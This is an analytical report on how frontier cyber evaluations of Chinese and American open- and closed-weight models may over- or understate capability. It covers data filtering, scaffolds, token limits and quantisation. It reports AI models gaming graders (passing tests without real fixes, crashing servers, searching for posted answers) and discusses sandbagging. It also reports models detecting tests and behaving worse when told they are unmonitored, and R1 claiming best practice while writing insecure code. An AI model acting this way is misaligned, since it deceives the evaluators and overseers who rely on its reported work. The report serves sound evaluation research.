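Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026. Moonshot says that it removed dangerous cyber-related material from the training data, and that this lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points.

This precaution stays with the weights, unlike a filter on a server. But K3.1 Pro scored 81 on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor. If the 9.5 points refer to the same benchmark, filtering prevented only about a sixth of the rise that would otherwise have occurred. Moonshot concluded that better coding data in general had made the model better at hacking. Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest cyber score of any open-weight model and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models.

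Z.ai and Concordia had recommended data filtering in their joint framework. Colville takes Moonshot's experience as a sign that filtering slows the growth of cyber ability but doesn't stop it, as long as models keep getting better at programming. This is weak evidence for a general rule, because it is one company's account of one model, measured on a test that nobody else can run. It is consistent, though, with Z.ai's report that GLM-5.3 became better at exploitation than the company intended.

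Moonshot said it released the model anyway to widen access to strong cyber defence "rather than concentrating it in a few proprietary systems". It also argued that K3.1 Pro had not extended the limits of AI hacking, because Mythos 5 scored three points higher on an important benchmark. In that comparison, Moonshot did not account for the difference in access, since Anthropic controls who uses Mythos 5.

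DeepSeek may be reconsidering its approach. On a panel at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen that November, one of its researchers acknowledged that open release could amplify AI's safety problems and said the company was exploring whether to restrict some model capabilities. He added that closed models carry risks too. His remarks did not commit DeepSeek to any action.

### How American developers' reports compare

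American developers also do much of their own testing. The Fudan researchers criticised the thin documentation of self-replication tests that OpenAI and Google DeepMind ran themselves. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 documents its tests rather well. For most of its benchmarks, it gives the scaffold's version number, the sampling settings, the time limits and the steps taken against cheating. This detail makes it possible to see the flaws in its ExploitGym comparison.

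Anthropic found that simple attacks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards but never Claude's. The Claude result is also a self-assessment, because Anthropic chose the attacks and tested its own product. The GLM-5.3 result is easier to trust because anyone can download that model and repeat the test.

American companies open their models to more outside checking, through partnerships with METR and by giving CAISI versions without system-level safeguards. They also restrict access for longer. DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts Z.ai's temporary delay with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Three days after the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells competing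 models, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

The most useful American precedent is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of how dangerous others could make its open-weight model gpt-oss. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, including by training it on capture-the-flag challenges. The fine-tuned versions still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and concluded that releasing it might slightly raise the biological capability available to the public but would not substantially advance what open models could do.

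This kind of test suits open-weight models because it accounts for what people can do to a model after downloading it, such as the further training that produced GLM-5.3. A similar test before GLM-5.2's release might have given some warning. That would have depended on how hard Z.ai tried, since a team that trains for a few days on modest data will underestimate what a determined group could achieve with more time and data. OpenAI's test had the same limit, and the company was judging its own effort as well as its own model.

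OpenAI's comparison with existing open models and Moonshot's defence of K3.1 Pro share a weakness. Each developer asks how much its own release adds to what is already available. If every new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release can pass while the total risk keeps rising. A fixed limit, such as refusing to publish the weights of any model that can complete a defined attack, would not rise with each release, though developers would still have to agree on where to set it.

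## How far the scores may understate or overstate the models

A fixed limit on releases would work only if test scores were close to what models can do. Some kinds of error lower scores and others raise them. Some affect all models about equally, so they distort the estimate of each model's ability but have little effect on the estimated lag between Chinese and American models.

### Scaffolds and prompts

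R1's scores from METR were probably too low. METR spent less than a week adjusting the scaffold, which noticeably improved R1's performance on the practice tasks. METR thought that more scaffold work might help further, and that training R1 for agent tasks probably would. METR used a temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) of 1.0 instead of the 0.5 to 0.7 that DeepSeek recommends, but found no significant difference between 1.0 and 0.6.

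METR doesn't say how large the improvement was, but a modest one can lengthen a time horizon considerably. With the slope of 0.6 assumed in the earlier example, raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 65% on tasks at its horizon would double that horizon.

UK AISI thinks its setup understated open-weight models only slightly, but a test by dualuse, a security research blog, suggests a larger error for some kinds of work. dualuse tested models on ten scenarios built from flaws its researchers had found, including one that allowed an account takeover at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Opus 4.6, whereas UK AISI rated GLM-5.1's successor, GLM-5.2, no higher than Opus 4.6 on short tasks and lower on the simulated network. The blog's sample was small and its tasks were different, so its result doesn't show that UK AISI was wrong.

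Even the wording of a prompt can change a ranking. GLM-5.2 scored ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on all three mathematics tests with Z.ai's recommended prompt. Without that prompt, CAISI reported drops of up to 10%, and a drop that large would have put GLM-5.2 behind on all three. The prompt mostly specifies the answer's format, so the lower scores may partly reflect answers that the grading program couldn't read.

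Using the same scaffold for every model may bring out some models' abilities better than others'. R1 couldn't call tools in the standard format, so a scaffold built around tool calls would have handicapped it more than its American rivals. This probably matters less for the Chinese models of 2026, whose developers have trained them as agents.

### Limits on tokens, time and money

An evaluator has to stop an agent at some point, and each kind of limit puts a different kind of model at a disadvantage.

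| Test | Limit on each run | Main disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| METR, general tasks | 8 million tokens and 10 hours | For models that think at length |
| METR, RE-Bench | 30 minutes | For models on slow servers |
| CAISI, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1 million weighted tokens | For models that think at length |
| CAISI, ExploitBench | 300 messages | For agents that work in many small steps |
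| UK AISI, short tasks | 2.5 million tokens | For models that think at length |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | 100 million tokens | For agents that keep rereading a long record |

METR says that a higher token limit might have raised R1's scores.

The two governments' token limits are closer than they look, because CAISI weights repeated text at only 2%. UK AISI's 100 million tokens seem to be mostly repeated text, since it estimates that a full run with DeepSeek V4 Pro costs only $1.19, while 100 million tokens of new input would have cost $174 at the price CAISI recorded that spring. A full UK AISI run would probably count as 2 to 5 million weighted tokens under CAISI's method, which is a few times the PortBench limit rather than a hundred times.

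Token limits seem to affect scores more than they affect the lag, since UK AISI's closest matches on short tasks stayed the same under a much higher limit.

Comparing models at equal cost instead of equal token counts would favor the Chinese ones. In its article on DeepSeek V4, dualuse argues that users usually run out of money before they reach a fixed token limit. UK AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. It found that Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 Pro $0.28, while Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 and GLM-5.2 $6.12.

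At those prices, one Opus 4.5 attempt costs as much as about 45 V4 Pro attempts, though the figures come from tasks that are easy for both models. For work that an attacker can retry in private, such as writing an exploit, a score based on equal tokens probably understates how useful a cheap model is.

### Further training and combinations of models

Further training can quickly make a release-day score outdated, as happened when Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. The Italian technology company noze notes that DeepSeek updated V4 Flash in the same way, with new training on an unchanged architecture.

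Other companies can also train an open-weight model further. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding program Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned of the model's origin only after an independent developer identified it, according to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Evaluators may therefore not know which products are built on a model they tested, let alone how the extra training changed it.

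Unlike OpenAI before it released gpt-oss, CAISI and UK AISI did not measure how much further training raises a model's agentic scores. The available evidence comes from improved versions and scaffolds, such as the one that raised GLM-5.2's PostTrainBench score.

Attackers also build their own scaffolds. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that someone used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026. Axios reports that researchers at the security firm Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. Neither account distinguishes what the agents did from what their operators did. A model that gets stuck when working alone on a simulated network may still be useful to someone who can help it past the difficult step.

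Users can also combine models. dualuse found that V4 Pro alone did not materially improve on the best open-weight results, but that it did when combined with GLM-5.1. The government evaluations score each model separately, so their scores do not include this gain.

### Answers in the training data and online

Scores can also be too high if a model saw the answers to a public benchmark during training, though results on CAISI's private PortBench did not clearly show that this helped Chinese developers more than American ones.

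Clark, who works for a competitor, suspects that Moonshot tuned Kimi K3 to the usual benchmarks, because the model scored close to the leading closed models on them but seemed brittle elsewhere. K3 later became the first open-weight model to finish one of Irregular's attack scenarios, so its ability can't come entirely from that tuning. But his suspicion fits K3's larger shortfall on the governments' exploit tests.

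An agent can also find an answer during the test, even if the answer wasn't in its training data. In late 2025, CAISI used a language model to search its records of agents' runs for this and other kinds of cheating, then had people check the successful cases. CAISI warns that the search could have missed some cheating.

Cybench's puzzles come from past hacking contests, and many contestants have posted their solutions. CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 successfully searched for these posts, one in which OpenAI's o3 did, and none for DeepSeek's R1 models or Alibaba's QwQ. On SWE-Bench Verified, o3 looked up newer versions of the code it was meant to fix in 2 of 498 tasks, and OpenAI's o4-mini passed 5 tasks by satisfying the automatic tests without properly fixing the fault. These cases are too few to change the overall comparison much.

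CVE-Bench had a more serious problem. Agents were supposed to exploit a particular flaw, but the grading program checked only whether the target server showed the expected effect. GPT-4o passed one task by sending endless random data until the server stopped responding. Opus 4 and several OpenAI models also passed tasks without using the intended flaw. CAISI examined only 15 tasks, so each task that a model always passed this way would add almost 7 points to its score. Opus 4 led DeepSeek V3.1 by 30 points on CVE-Bench in CAISI's 2025 evaluation. If that evaluation used the same tasks, these loopholes could explain part of the lead, though CAISI doesn't say how many of Opus 4's successes depended on them.

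In those tests, cheating inflated the American scores more than the Chinese ones, although R1 and Qwen3-235B also tried to cheat by guessing Cybench answers, without success. CAISI describes the two models that found answers online as more recent and more capable agents, so Chinese models may cheat more successfully as they improve. Kimi K2.5's violations in PostTrainBench are some evidence of this.

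Evaluators can close many of these loopholes. According to noze, when Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, it removed the code's revision history, gave the agent no web tools and allowed it to reach only two sites for installing software. These precautions can't stop a model from using memorised code, as GLM-5.3 did in Irregular's tests.

### Hosting and compression

The same weights can perform differently on different servers, because a host may use the wrong settings, cut off long answers or compress the model. For R1, METR found that the American host's speed varied but was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

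METR also ignored runs that ended in server errors. The agent probably caused some of these errors, for example by using up the machine's memory. Leaving out those runs would overstate the agent's performance. METR doesn't say how many runs this affected.

CAISI had more control over GLM-5.2 because it ran the weights itself. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings, which included keeping the model's earlier reasoning in the record. It used a quantised version, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the weights take up but makes the calculations less precise.

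Before relying on this setup, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's scores on the science test GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics test AIME 2026. This was a sensible check for gross errors, and it would work even if contamination had inflated Z.ai's scores, because both organisations ran the same model.

But both tests consist of separate questions with short answers, and small errors can add up over a long task. If quantisation lowered a model's chance of getting each step right from 99% to 98.5%, the difference on single questions would be within CAISI's 2-point margin of error. Over 100 steps with no chance to correct a mistake, the success rate would fall from 37% to 22%. Real agents can correct some mistakes, so the actual loss would be smaller. CAISI did not publish a comparison of the two versions on an agent task.

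Because Z.ai seems to serve the 8-bit version, CAISI's scores should be close to what Z.ai's customers get. Someone who compresses the model further to fit cheaper hardware will probably get worse performance. CAISI also warns that tests through Z.ai's service could give different results, especially for security and safeguards, since a host can add filters that the downloaded weights lack.

### Sandbagging and recognising a test

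A model could also score too low by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. METR did not check whether R1 could do this and says its evaluations aren't robust against sandbagging. R1's failures, such as inventing the output of commands, look more like incompetence.

Some evidence suggests that newer Chinese models recognise tests. MEXC's *Can AI Safety Tests Be Trusted After Kimi Scores 60% Awareness?* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report on work by Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore. The lab adapted an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where its goals or continued operation are under threat. It found that several Chinese models recognised the test and changed their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for awareness.

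Contrived stories of this kind may be easier to recognise as tests than programming tasks are. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is also not necessarily hiding its skill. The finding therefore casts more doubt on tests of conduct, such as whether a model copies itself unasked, than on tests of ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory similarly found that R1-0528 gave harmful answers much more often when told that nobody was monitoring it.

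Open weights give evaluators a partial check on sandbagging. Evaluators can briefly train a model on similar tasks and see whether its score rises by more than the training could plausibly explain. Interpreting the result would require judgement, because a quick improvement might also come from the model learning to format its commands better.

### The House committees' claim about hidden behaviour

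The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee goes further, claiming that Chinese models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to the press release, House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees' two Republican chairmen released the report after an investigation that began in April.

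As evidence for the claim about hidden behaviour, Bot Mutiny cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. It also cites evidence that Z.ai's newest open-weight model can build complete exploits, and that someone could cut its refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. The exploit and refusal results are serious, but they don't support the claim, because evaluators found both through testing.

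The code research, probably the security company CrowdStrike's 2025 study of R1, is more relevant. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that CrowdStrike combined 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran each combination five times, for 30,250 tests.

When prompts contained no political trigger words, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share with severe vulnerabilities rose to 27.2%, according to The Hacker News (2025). In one example from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, R1 wrote secure payment code for an ordinary prompt. When the prompt mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into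 the program and produced invalid code, while claiming to follow best practices.

The size of the effect is uncertain. If each set of words was tested 250 times, 27.2% would be 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance could produce a few differences that large among 121 comparisons. But CrowdStrike found worse code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and a consistent pattern across related subjects is harder to explain by chance.

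SecurityBrief New Zealand reports an analysis suggesting that nobody designed R1 to write insecure code, and that training it to follow Chinese censorship rules may have accidentally linked these subjects with insecure code. The effect would still matter to users whose prompts mention them.

Uren calls the House report "a bit handwavy" about risks and argues that any AI system, wherever it comes from, may have security problems that are hard to detect. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees studied, already treats its models' outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies sides with the committees in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), saying that companies will ignore security problems to save money. His argument is a reason to worry about careless adoption, but it isn't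 evidence of hidden behaviour.

The committees are right that standard benchmarks can miss behaviour that depends on unusual words in a prompt. CAISI's coding tests, for example, aren't designed to vary the customer's politics or location. The public evidence doesn't show how common such behaviour is in the Chinese models of 2026, and the committees also relied on classified briefings that outsiders can't assess. CrowdStrike found the effect by running the same coding tasks with and without sensitive terms, and other evaluators could do the same with newer Chinese and American models.
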